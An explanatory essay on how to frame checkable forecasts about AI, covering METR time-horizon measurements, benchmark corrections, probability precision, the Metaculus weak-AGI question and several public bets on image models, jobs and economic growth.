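In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The extra-hard set, Tier 4, shrank from 50 problems to 43. If someone had forecast in 2025 that an AI would solve at least 45 Tier 4 problems, the forecast could now come true only on the old version, and only if someone kept running a test with known errors.

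In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix problems in real software. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved everything correctly could therefore have scored as low as about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. A forecast that some model would reach 95% might have failed because of the bad tests, or succeeded because of the leaked problems. OpenAI has also withdrawn its support for a second SWE-bench test.

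If a company withdraws from a test, others can still run it, so the forecast can still be resolved. But a forecast that relies only on the score OpenAI publishes for each new model may lose its source.

Even a small correction can matter when a result is near the threshold. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes. On 3 March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimate to 293. A forecast that the model's horizon would be at least 300 minutes would have been right in February and wrong a month later, although the model hadn't changed. The simplest protection is to set the date on which the judge reads the figure and ignore later corrections.

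### Which models and which tasks

METR tries to test notable public models, but it doesn't test them all. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable ones. In August 2026 it still had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The best AI may therefore be a different system from the best model METR has measured, with no METR figure of its own.

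The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of model. Under METR's strictest rule, Sol could do about half of the tasks that take people 11 hours. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed only 46% of its own research tasks that take two to four hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

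In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar comparison for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. He puts their length at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, compared with about four hours on METR's chart. His OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He concludes that the charts badly mislead people about what AI can do in real work.

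METR would accept much of this, and says its timings fit a new hire better than someone who already knows the project. So the chart is a poor guide to OpenAI's tasks, though it isn't wrong about METR's. If two people forecast "software tasks" a year ahead, one with METR's tasks in mind and the other with OpenAI's, their forecasts could differ by a factor of 15 even if they agreed about progress.

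According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update of 20 November included new tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A forecast about tasks that a program can mark doesn't cover this kind of work.

### Why the probability should be a number

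In 1951 Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, helped write an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He had meant a chance of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Other phrases are just as vague. Tetlock, in *How much better can we get*, gives a range of 5% to 42% for "some chance" and 11% to 83% for "risky". If a company would prepare for a new AI ability only when its probability exceeds 25%, it can't decide whether to prepare based on a forecast of "some chance".

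Forecasts about world politics become less accurate when their percentages are rounded to match verbal categories such as "likely", which covers everything from 55% to 80% on the official American scale. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this on 888,328 forecasts given as percentages. They sorted the forecasts into bins that correspond to common verbal expressions, including the ones US intelligence analysts are supposed to use, gave all the forecasts in a bin the same value, and scored them again. The coarser forecasts consistently did worse, and this didn't depend on extreme forecasts or on a particular scoring rule. People who prefer words often say that a figure such as 37% is falsely precise, since nobody can know the chance of a unique event so exactly, but if the extra precision had been arbitrary, removing it would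 have made little difference to the scores.

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy when their forecasts were put on coarser scales. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that coarse scales discard the beliefs of the "most accurate and thoughtful forecasters". In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe an analysis in which the top forecasters lost accuracy even when Mellers rounded their figures to the nearest 5%, while ordinary forecasters lost little even when she rounded to the nearest 20%.

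Friedman added that precision helped especially with very rare events. Suppose forecasts are rounded to the middle of one of three equal steps. A forecast of 2% becomes about 17%, and if the true chance is 2%, the average Brier score worsens from 0.020 to 0.041. A forecast of 45% becomes 50%, and if the true chance is 45%, the average score worsens only from 0.2475 to 0.25. People with little idea of what will happen tend to stay near the middle, so rounding hardly changes their scores.

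These forecasts were about politics, and nobody has shown that people can distinguish 37% from 38% when they forecast AI. Tetlock claims only that good forecasters try to make many distinctions, not that anyone can make a hundred. For AI, steps of five percentage points are probably small enough in the middle of the scale, but near the ends the difference between 1% and 5% can matter a lot.

### Building a question about software tasks

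We can now turn "AI will get better at long software tasks" into a forecast that passes the test. The forecast will cover the best model that a company has released to the public and METR has measured. It will use the model's 80% time horizon on METR's tasks, since people who want to hand over long jobs need the model to succeed most of the time. It will also follow METR's standard procedure, which counts cheating as failure.

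The deadline will be the end of 2027, but the question has to specify whether a model must be released or its result published by then. METR says that an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and that results can be published long after measurement starts. If the horizon doubles every four months, missing the last two months of releases lowers the best result by about 30%. The question will therefore cover models released by 31 December 2027 and give METR until 31 March 2028 to publish.

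The threshold takes more thought. In May 2026, METR's longest 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. From then until the end of 2027 is just under 20 months:

horizon at the end of 2027 = 3.1 hours × 2^(19.75 ÷ doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Doublings | 80% horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.9 | about 95 hours |
| 5 months | 4.0 | about 48 hours |
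| 7 months | 2.8 | about 22 hours |

"Over 3 hours" would be useless as a threshold because it was already true in May. A threshold of 48 hours separates people who expect the recent four-month doubling time to continue from people who expect a return to the older seven-month doubling time. It is also close to halfway between their forecasts, measured in doublings.

Neither group should be certain about its own forecast. If each expects to be off by typically one doubling in either direction, following a bell curve, the four-month group should give a model an 84% chance of reaching 48 hours, and the seven-month group should give it 13%. An observer who thinks the groups are equally likely to be right should put the chance just under 50%. If a model reaches 48 hours, she should raise her probability that the four-month group is right to about 87%, and if none does, she should lower it to about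 16%. If she learned only that some model had exceeded 3 hours, that probability would stay at 50%.

A forecaster can also give a range instead of a threshold. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a median forecast of 24 hours for METR's longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. If her beliefs roughly followed a bell curve when the horizon is measured in doublings, they implied about a 12% chance of 48 hours or more. A reader can work out a probability for any other threshold in the same way. But she still needed a rule about cheating, because METR's three estimates for Sol lie below her range, above it and far above it.

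The starting value also needs care. Naam gives 4 hours for Mythos Preview at 80%, not 3 hours 6 minutes. At a four-month doubling time, that difference equals about six weeks of progress. More importantly, METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and expanded its tasks. Anyone writing the question after that date should take the starting value from the new measurements and recalculate the threshold. The May value is good enough to show how the threshold works, but combining it with the new tasks could build an error into the forecast.

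### What if METR can't measure that far?

Both forecasts for the end of 2027, 22 hours and 95 hours, are above the 16-hour limit of the tasks METR was using in May. The November update added much longer tasks, but its full title says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The question therefore needs a fallback rule in case the tasks can't measure the result.

If METR can't give an exact figure but is confident that the horizon is at least 48 hours, the forecast should count as having come true. Cancelling the forecast whenever METR can't measure the result would be unfair to people who expect fast progress, because fast progress is what pushes models beyond the range of the tests. The forecast might be cancelled when the optimists were right, whereas METR could probably still measure slow progress, and the sceptics would win.

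A new set of tasks or a new way of timing people can make every model's horizon longer or shorter at once. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A 36-hour horizon would rise to between 46 and 53 hours, which could be on either side of the threshold. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

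The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which suggests setting the threshold as a multiple. Forty-eight hours is 15.5 times the May figure for Mythos Preview. If METR measures both models in the same way, an error that doubles every horizon cancels out. ErnestScribbler mentions that METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that wouldn't cancel. The multiple also works only if METR measures the old model again. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it remeasured only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

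If METR closes or publishes nothing suitable, somebody has to run a substitute test. Three judges could give the best available model 20 new software tasks that each take skilled people about 48 hours, and require it to complete 16. This test is rough, because a model with a true success rate of 80% on such tasks would pass only about 63% of the time, though one with a true rate of 60% would pass only 5% of the time. Timing one person on each task would take 960 hours of skilled work, so the parties should agree beforehand who pays.

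The complete question might read as follows:

> Will a company release a model to the public by 31 December 2027 whose 80% time horizon is at least 48 hours? The answer comes from METR's published figures as they stand on 31 March 2028. METR's standard procedure applies, and cheating counts as failure. If METR has by then measured Claude Mythos Preview with the same tasks and method as the new model, the threshold is 15.5 times Mythos Preview's horizon instead of 48 hours. A lower limit at or above the threshold counts as yes. Figures that METR calls unreliable do not count. If METR has published no usable figure for any model released in the second half of 2027, three judges named today will test the public model with the highest score on Epoch's index on 20 new software tasks that each take skilled people about 48 hours. The answer is then yes if the model completes at least 16 of them.

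A forecaster can now answer "55%", and the clairvoyant would need almost no further clarification. The judges can settle the few remaining questions, such as who counts as skilled, and the parties can reduce the risk of a bad ruling by choosing judges they both trust.

METR may not be a fully independent source, either. It tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. This is a small worry for a question about public models, but it would be a much larger one for a forecast about models that only the company can use.

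### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

Detailed criteria can still go wrong. The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question about when someone will devise, test and announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Forecasters' dates for it have moved a great deal over the years. A single system has to be able to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat by text and try to tell the machine from a person
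- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- score as well as the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

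The system must also be unified enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress in the game. This requirement is meant to exclude four separate programs packaged as one system.

When Metaculus opened the question in 2020, its criteria were a sensible attempt to describe a machine with broad abilities. But the Loebner Prize held its last contest in 2019, and nobody ever won the silver prize. A clairvoyant would find no verdict from the contest on a modern chatbot, and would have to ask how strict the judges should be and how long they may talk.

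The maths criterion has a different flaw. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on SAT maths, well above the required level. But the company disclosed almost nothing about its training data, so outsiders couldn't check whether the model met the limit of ten SAT exams in training. Models that learn from a large part of the web have very probably seen more. The limit was meant to ensure that the system could reason and hadn't just practised, which is reasonable. But it means that a model could prove new theorems and still fail this criterion because its training data included too many exams.

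The Montezuma's Revenge criterion requires someone to test a system on the game. A company that sells programming help has little reason to spend money on testing its system on a video game from 1984. A system that could meet all the criteria might therefore exist for a year or more before anyone showed that it did.

Requiring all four criteria also makes the date later than people may expect from the title. If each criterion had an 80% chance of being met by some date, and the four were independent, the chance that all were met would be 41%. The true figure would be higher because they aren't independent: a better model helps with several of them. But the date still depends on whichever criterion is met last. It may mostly be a forecast of when someone tests a chatbot on an Atari game, though a reader who sees only the headline date could easily take it for a forecast of when AI becomes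 broadly capable.

### Scott Alexander's bet about pictures

In June 2022 image models were bad at prompts that combined several details. A model asked for a woman with a raven on her shoulder might draw the woman with feathers. Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that models would be able to handle such prompts by 1 June 2025. They agreed on five prompts, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. A model would produce ten images for each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least three prompts each had an image that was correct in every detail.

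These terms are much better than "image models will improve" because they include details that affect the outcome, such as the number of attempts. Suppose each image a model generates has a 20% chance of being correct. With one image per prompt, the model would have about a 6% chance of succeeding on at least three of the five prompts, as the bet requires. With ten images per prompt, it would have an 89% chance of producing at least one correct image for each prompt, and about a 99% chance of succeeding on at least three.

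In September 2022, Alexander announced that he had won a three-year bet in three months. Someone with access to Imagen, a Google model that the public couldn't yet use, had tried the prompts for him, and he judged that three of the five had succeeded. But Google didn't let Imagen draw people, so the prompts asked for robots instead. Readers objected to the robots and argued that several details were wrong.

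The terms had no rule about changing the prompts and no independent judge. Alexander could reasonably argue that replacing a farmer with a robot made no difference to whether a model can put a basketball in the right hands, and his critics could just as reasonably object that the prompt was for a farmer. The two men also hadn't agreed how visible a small detail must be before an image is correct "in every particular", so people could dispute whether a bell on a llama's tail was clear enough to count.

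Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, then had his staff evaluate the images. They concluded that Imagen had not met the terms. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the original deadline. By 2025 ChatGPT's image generator could produce the scenes correctly. Chen, now the official judge, ruled that Alexander had won.

Alexander was right that image models would improve enough by his deadline, but he claimed victory too early. If the bet had named Chen in June 2022 and required the exact prompts, Alexander would have known in September that he had to wait.

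## What must a forecast of AI's effects on work and the economy specify?

Edwin Chen could settle the bet about image models by looking at the images. A bet about jobs is harder to settle, because people lose and find work for many reasons. It is also harder to get right. According to TBPN Digest, Fredrik deBoer was at high school in 1998 when a distinguished geneticist told his class that, because of the Human Genome Project, nobody would work as a doctor a decade later. The project's scientists announced in 2003 that they had finished, but the job of doctor still exists.

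A forecast of AI's economic effects combines at least three predictions: what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them (economists call this adoption or diffusion), and what will change as a result. Someone could predict the first correctly and still be wrong about the effect on jobs. Suppose a model learns to translate contracts as well as the staff of a translation agency. The agency may hardly use the model if its clients insist on a human translator. If the agency does use the model, it might dismiss half its staff, or it might cut its prices and win enough new work to keep them all.

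Alexander gives separate forecasts for ability and adoption. Besides his 25% chance of AGI by 2027, he estimates the "diffusion gap", the time between the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when AI does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. If the two forecasts are independent, there is about a 6% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and does half of all knowledge work within three years of arriving.

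They may not be independent. Alexander thinks that a sufficiently intelligent AI could organise its own adoption, for example by doing the work of an IT department that a firm would otherwise have to hire. But he also expects regulation to cause much of the delay in adoption, and he notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. Neither of his forecasts is about unemployment. If AI did half of today's knowledge work, people might do the other half, or work that doesn't exist yet.

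### Asking about each step separately

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups what AI will be able to do, what will happen to the American economy and which policies they would support. The groups were academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with unusually accurate records, and the general public. The survey had no separate question about adoption, so respondents had to account for it in their economic forecasts.

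Respondents first forecast growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050, all things considered. They then gave the chance of each of three scenarios for AI in 2030, and forecast the economy again as if each had come true:

| Scenario for 2030 | Freelance software work | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI handles half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes |
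| Moderate | AI can do almost all the jobs that take five days | Do the dishes as quickly as people |
| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers | Help in any home or factory in the world |

Karger and colleagues told respondents that these scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. But an ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. This standard is much stricter than a benchmark score, and it rules out cost and unreliability, two common reasons for not using a new system. A forecaster who defines capability by test scores should therefore expect a longer delay between capability and adoption.

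The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. Yet the median respondent in every group expected GDP, the economy's total output, to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with the usual official and private forecasts of 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. If progress is rapid, the experts expected growth of around 4% a year and a fall in labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

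An all-things-considered forecast can hide the scenarios behind it. Suppose an economist gives slow, moderate and rapid AI progress chances of 40%, 40% and 20%, and expects economic growth of 2%, 2.5% and 4% in those scenarios. Her overall forecast is 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.6%. A reader who sees only the 2.6% would not know that she sees a 20% chance of 4% growth, a rate America last achieved regularly in the decades after the Second World War.

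Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how quickly it would arrive. For example, if two economists both give rapid progress a 30% chance but expect growth of 3% and 8% if it happens, their overall growth forecasts differ by 1.5 percentage points, assuming they otherwise agree. If they instead agree that growth would be 4% with rapid progress and 2% without it, but give rapid progress chances of 20% and 40%, their forecasts differ by only 0.4 points.

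Some of what the survey counts as disagreement about economics may really be disagreement about AI. The scenarios stop in 2030 but the economic forecasts run to 2050, so two economists who accept the same scenario can still expect very different AI in 2045. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one respondent might imagine a system that barely meets the description and another a system far more intelligent than any person. If most of the disagreement about growth is still about economics, even a perfect forecast of AI in 2030 would leave most of it unsettled.

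Published estimates differ widely too, even for near-term AI. Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. He thinks most of the tasks AI can currently affect are low in value, hard to automate reliably, or both. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, based on the tasks GPT-4 could do with suitable software around it. Their figure depends on adoption and on how many tasks are profitable to automate. Over ten years, 0.07 points a year adds up to less than 1%, and 1.3 points to about 14%.

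### More code than software

Programming is a good place to look for gaps between the steps because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves records. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, was 2.09 times the baseline. That is a large effect, but the number would also double if developers split each change into two, and a colleague still has to review every pull request.

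Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the effect shrank at later stages. Software releases rose by 30%, and downloads showed no matching increase. A forecast of "the effect of AI on software" could refer to any of these three measures, so it must specify which one.

One possible reason for the gap between code and releases is that AI speeds up only part of the work. If writing code takes a share s of the time behind a release, and AI makes that part k times as fast, then

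releases compared with before = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

An increase of 180% makes k equal to 2.8. If writing code took 36% of the time, releases would rise to 1.3 times their old level, matching the 30% increase that Demirer and colleagues found. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases to only about 1.6 times their old level, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and fix what breaks. The 36% is a guess chosen to fit the 30% result, and the two measured figures may not describe the same developers, so the calculation shows only that the numbers are compatible with a simple bottleneck.

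Downloads may be flat because the extra software isn't much use to anyone, or because users haven't found it yet. Downloads may also be the wrong measure. For example, a hospital that builds its own scheduling tool could save its staff hours a week without adding to the download count.

### What counts as using AI

Survey estimates of AI adoption can vary widely with the wording of the question. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes. When it asked about use in any business function, about 18% did. A bakery whose owner uses a chatbot to write job adverts could honestly answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

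Putting the two figures on one chart would show adoption rising by 80% even if no firm had changed what it does. The wording also determines how bold a forecast is. A prediction that 25% of firms will use AI by the end of 2027 implies 150% growth from 10%, but only about 40% growth from 18%.

A forecaster also has to specify the population. A survey that counts every firm equally gives a corner shop the same weight as Walmart. If large firms adopt AI first, the share of workers whose employer uses it will be higher than the share of firms that use it. The share of workers who use AI themselves is a third measure. Employment figures also depend on who is counted. The 62% participation rate in Karger and colleagues' survey includes retired people, while the rate for Americans aged 25 to 54 is well over 80%. A rate of 68% would therefore be a large drop for that age group but an increase on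 the survey's measure.

### Freddie deBoer's seventeen conditions

In February 2026 deBoer offered Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that the American economy would remain basically normal for three years. He chose the economy because its terms are "more-or-less objective and measurable", as Kling quotes him, and because AI's supporters claim it is about to revolutionise everything. If they are right, he argued, the change should show up in the statistics. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists all 17 conditions that must hold on 14 February 2029. These are the main ones:

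| Measure | DeBoer's condition |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | 18% or less |
| Labour force participation, ages 25 to 54 | At least 68% |
| Jobs in any single official occupational category | Not down by 50% or more |
| GDP after inflation, compared with February 2026 | Between 30% lower and 35% higher |
| Labour productivity growth | At most 8% in any year and 20% over the three years |
| S&P 500 share index, compared with February 2026 | Between 60% lower and 225% higher |
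| Employment in professional and business services | Not down by more than 35% |
| Share of income going to the top 1% | Below 35% |

As Kling pointed out, deBoer is at a disadvantage because he loses if even one of the 17 conditions fails. Kling thought the condition about occupational categories was rash, because a tiny category could go from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 and deBoer would lose even if the rest of the economy carried on as before. The terms don't define a category. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into 23 major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations. It would be astonishing if any major group lost half its workers within three years, but a loss that large is much more plausible in a detailed occupation. A trader on Manifold suggested interpreters and translators, whose work AI already does fairly well.

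Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions, at one point gave deBoer a 61% chance of meeting all the conditions. In Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, where traders bet on each condition separately, the job categories condition had the lowest chance, at 71%, followed by productivity at 78%.

A job category can also grow or shrink because statisticians redefine it. One trader noted that the Bureau had forecast 23% growth in healthcare support jobs between 2014 and 2024, and that the actual figure was 88%. Part of the difference came from a 2018 revision of the official categories, which moved personal care aides into healthcare support from another group and so shrank that group on paper. A bet on job categories should therefore use the definitions in force on the day the parties agree to it.

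Other conditions have similar gaps. DeBoer requires the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, to be below 0.60. America's is under 0.5 for income but over 0.8 for wealth, so if the condition covered wealth, he would have lost on the day he made the offer. He obviously meant income, but the terms should specify it. Several of the figures for 14 February 2029 also won't exist on that date, since GDP for a quarter comes out after the quarter ends and data on top incomes take even longer.

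The opposite complaint is that the conditions are too generous to deBoer. GDP could grow by 10% a year for three years, which no large rich economy has done in recent memory, and he would still meet the GDP condition. Growth under the rapid scenario in the Chicago survey would be around 4% a year, or about 12% over the period, far below his limit. Unemployment could also reach 17% without violating the conditions. One Manifold trader refused to bet because an outcome just short of deBoer's limits would support Alexander's view of AI but still count as a win for deBoer.

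DeBoer defended his limits in a comment on Kling's post, saying he found it hard to set any that a catastrophe unrelated to AI wouldn't cross. The pandemic had pushed unemployment to about 15% only a few years earlier. Since his terms didn't specify a cause, that is a good reason for a limit as high as 18%. He could have set tighter limits and cancelled the bet if there was a war or pandemic, but then somebody would have had to decide what counted as one and how much of a bad year to blame on it.

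Alexander did not accept the bet and instead offered a ten-year version, which deBoer saw as a retreat. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, a post on the blog Precariat Musings, quotes him as putting his median date for AGI in the early 2030s, saying effects this profound might take a few more years, and offering "the same bet for 2036".

If the bet ran for ten years instead of three, the two bettors would have to restate its limits as yearly rates or recalculate them to keep it as hard as before. A 35% increase in GDP takes growth of 10.5% a year over three years but only about 3% a year over ten. The 20% cap on productivity growth would be even tighter, at about 1.8% a year. According to TBPN Digest, productivity grew by 1.4% a year over the past decade and by 2.7% in 2025, so deBoer would lose if it kept growing at the 2025 rate, even without a revolution.

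### Fifteen per cent in one year

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others bet on a much simpler measure, whether real US GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). At growth of 2% a year, a 15% increase takes about seven years.

MacAskill put up $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on fast growth, and Andrew Ho bet $100,000 against each of them. All three bets are at 4 to 1. If p is the chance of fast growth, MacAskill breaks even on average when his expected gain equals his expected loss:

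p × $40,000 = (1 − p) × $10,000

so p = 10,000 ÷ 50,000, or 20%. MacAskill should accept if he thinks the chance is higher than that, and Moll if he thinks it is lower. The bet therefore gives only a limit on what each of them believes. MacAskill might think the chance is 22% or 70%, and a reader who wants his forecast would still have to ask him.

Even the 20% assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the winner in either future. The parties adjust the stakes for inflation, but an economy growing that fast might make everybody so rich that an extra $100,000 would matter less. If Cohen thought a dollar would be worth only half as much to him in that future, he would need at least a one-in-three chance of winning to take the bet. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so their value to him depends on how much good the money could still do by then.

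Most of the terms deal with ways in which the number could mislead:

- Growth counts only above the previous peak. If output per person fell from 100 to 88 and then recovered to 102, it would have grown by 16% in a year, but it would be only 2% above where it started. This nearly happened after the pandemic slump of 2020, when GDP grew by about 12% in a year. The terms compare each quarter with the highest quarter recorded up to a year before it.
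- The fast-growth side wins as soon as any official release shows a qualifying quarter, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. If the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate for that quarter.
- Only human beings count as the population. If output rose by 20% in a country of 350 million people and statisticians began to count 70 million AI systems as residents, output "per person" would not have risen at all.

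The rule about revisions slightly favours the side betting on fast growth. A first estimate of 15.6% would win the bet even if the government later lowered it to 14.8%, whereas the other side can win only after the figures for the last quarter of 2033 come out. This hardly matters here, since a forecast of ordinary growth would be badly wrong at either figure. The rule would matter a lot with a threshold of 3%, where normal revisions could easily decide the result.

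If the government stops publishing the series, or the parties disagree, a neutral arbiter will decide. The parties haven't named one yet, and they will probably find it easier to agree on someone now than during a dispute over $240,000.

### Official figures or real output

A simple official measure can miss what the bettors care about. Suppose people who used to pay a lawyer $500 for a will get an equally good one from a chatbot for $1. Real GDP holds up if statisticians treat this as the same service at a lower price, but falls if they record only that people have stopped paying lawyers. AI could do a huge amount of useful work that appears in the statistics late or not at all.

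Karnofsky and Caplan tried to make their disagreement about AI specific by betting on the world economy. In Caplan's summary, Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the economy dramatically, for good or ill, while Caplan expects the change to take decades, as it did with electricity. Caplan then calls this summary "vague poetry" and gives the literal terms, under which Karnofsky wins if world output quadruples or halves. Caplan, who judges the bet, promises to count production that official figures might leave out, such as goods that autonomous AIs build in outer space and no human buys.

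MacAskill and Moll need to trust the government's statisticians, while Karnofsky is relying on Caplan to judge his bet fairly. An official series is probably the better choice for a bet between strangers. But over a period as long as Karnofsky's, the official definition of output may well stop making sense. In that case, it would be useful to have a judge who understands what the bet was about. Caplan has named three substitutes in case he dies before the bet is settled.

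Both bets are about explosive growth, but one could be won and the other lost. World output would quadruple in 20 years if it grew by 7.2% a year. If the United States shared in that growth but never grew by 15% in a single year, Karnofsky would win and MacAskill would lose. If American output per person jumped by 15% in 2032 and then went back to growing by 2% a year, MacAskill would win and Karnofsky would probably lose. A forecaster therefore has to choose whether to predict the level of output or its growth rate, and over what period.

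The direction of the change in output also matters. If AI caused a catastrophe that halved world output, Karnofsky would win and MacAskill would lose, even though few people would say AI had turned out to be unimportant.

### Was it AI?

Karnofsky originally claimed that things would get crazy "due to AI", but those words are not in the conditions for winning his bet. A nuclear war that halved world output would also win him the bet. DeBoer's conditions don't mention AI either, and neither does the growth condition in MacAskill's bet.

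Leaving out the cause gives the parties a bet they can settle. A judge can look up the unemployment rate, but economists might argue for years about how much of a rise was due to AI. Companies' own explanations are little help because, as DeBoer points out in TBPN Digest's account, a firm cutting jobs would rather credit AI than admit it had hired too many people.

The result may then reveal very little about AI. Suppose an observer gives a 10% chance that AI disrupts the economy by 2029. If it does, she thinks there is an 80% chance that at least one of deBoer's conditions fails. If it doesn't, she thinks there is still a 15% chance that one fails by accident. When she hears that deBoer has lost, she should raise her probability that AI disrupted the economy to

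(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 37%

She should still think an accident is the more likely explanation, at least until she finds out which condition failed. A halving of the number of translators would have very different implications from a banking crisis.

The 15% threshold in MacAskill's bet largely avoids this problem, because it is hard to think of anything besides AI that would make the American economy grow so fast. Suppose the same observer thinks AI has a 10% chance of transforming the economy by 2033, and that such growth has a 50% chance of happening if it does and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't. After a year of 15% growth, she should be about 98% sure that AI was responsible. Bettors can therefore leave out the cause fairly safely if they choose an outcome that almost nothing but AI could produce. But the result of such a bet can't show whether AI had a moderate effect.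 If AI doubled the growth of output per person from 2% to 4% a year, Moll would win and could still have been wrong about how much AI matters.

A forecast that AI will have an effect of ordinary size has to include a comparison, as recent research on young workers shows. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others since generative AI became widespread. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it wasn't linked to whether firms had adopted AI. Something else may have reduced hiring in those occupations, or AI may have affected firms that didn't use it, for instance by taking their customers.

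A forecast about young workers could build in both comparisons:

> Between October 2022 and December 2028, will the number of Americans aged 22 to 25 working in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations fall by at least 25% relative to the number in the least exposed fifth? The occupation list and payroll data are those Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used in 2025. The fall must also be at least 10 percentage points larger at firms that were using AI by the end of 2026 than at other firms. Two labour economists named today will decide which firms were using AI and use the first data published for December 2028.

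The first condition would be met if jobs fell by 10% in the exposed occupations and grew by 20% in the others, since 0.9 ÷ 1.2 is 0.75. Young people could then have more jobs overall, so the question covers where AI moves work but not total unemployment. Meeting the second condition would make AI a more likely cause but wouldn't prove that it was responsible, because firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having hired too many programmers in 2021.

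The experts in the Chicago survey estimated how many jobs will have been lost to AI by 2050. Even Howard's clairvoyant, who can see everything that will happen, couldn't check their answer, because it depends on how many people would have been working in 2050 without AI. Only an experiment would deal with this problem properly. A company with 200 call-centre teams could give an AI system to 100 of them at random, and a forecaster could predict the difference in staffing a year later, but nobody can run such an experiment on the American economy.

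## How have specific AI forecasts turned out?

Anyone can check a forecast of AI progress once its deadline has passed, unlike a claim about how the American economy would have done without AI. Some of the forecasts that have come due are from expert panels, and some are from people who wrote them down mainly for their own use.

*My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* (2023) lists what AI would probably be able to do in each year up to 2026. Someone working in field robotics wrote it in October 2023 to help choose a project that might take years. The writer calls the entries mostly intuitive guesses and gives each a chance of about 40% to 70%. Writing them down still turned beliefs like "X will get better over time" into rough dates by which X might be practical.

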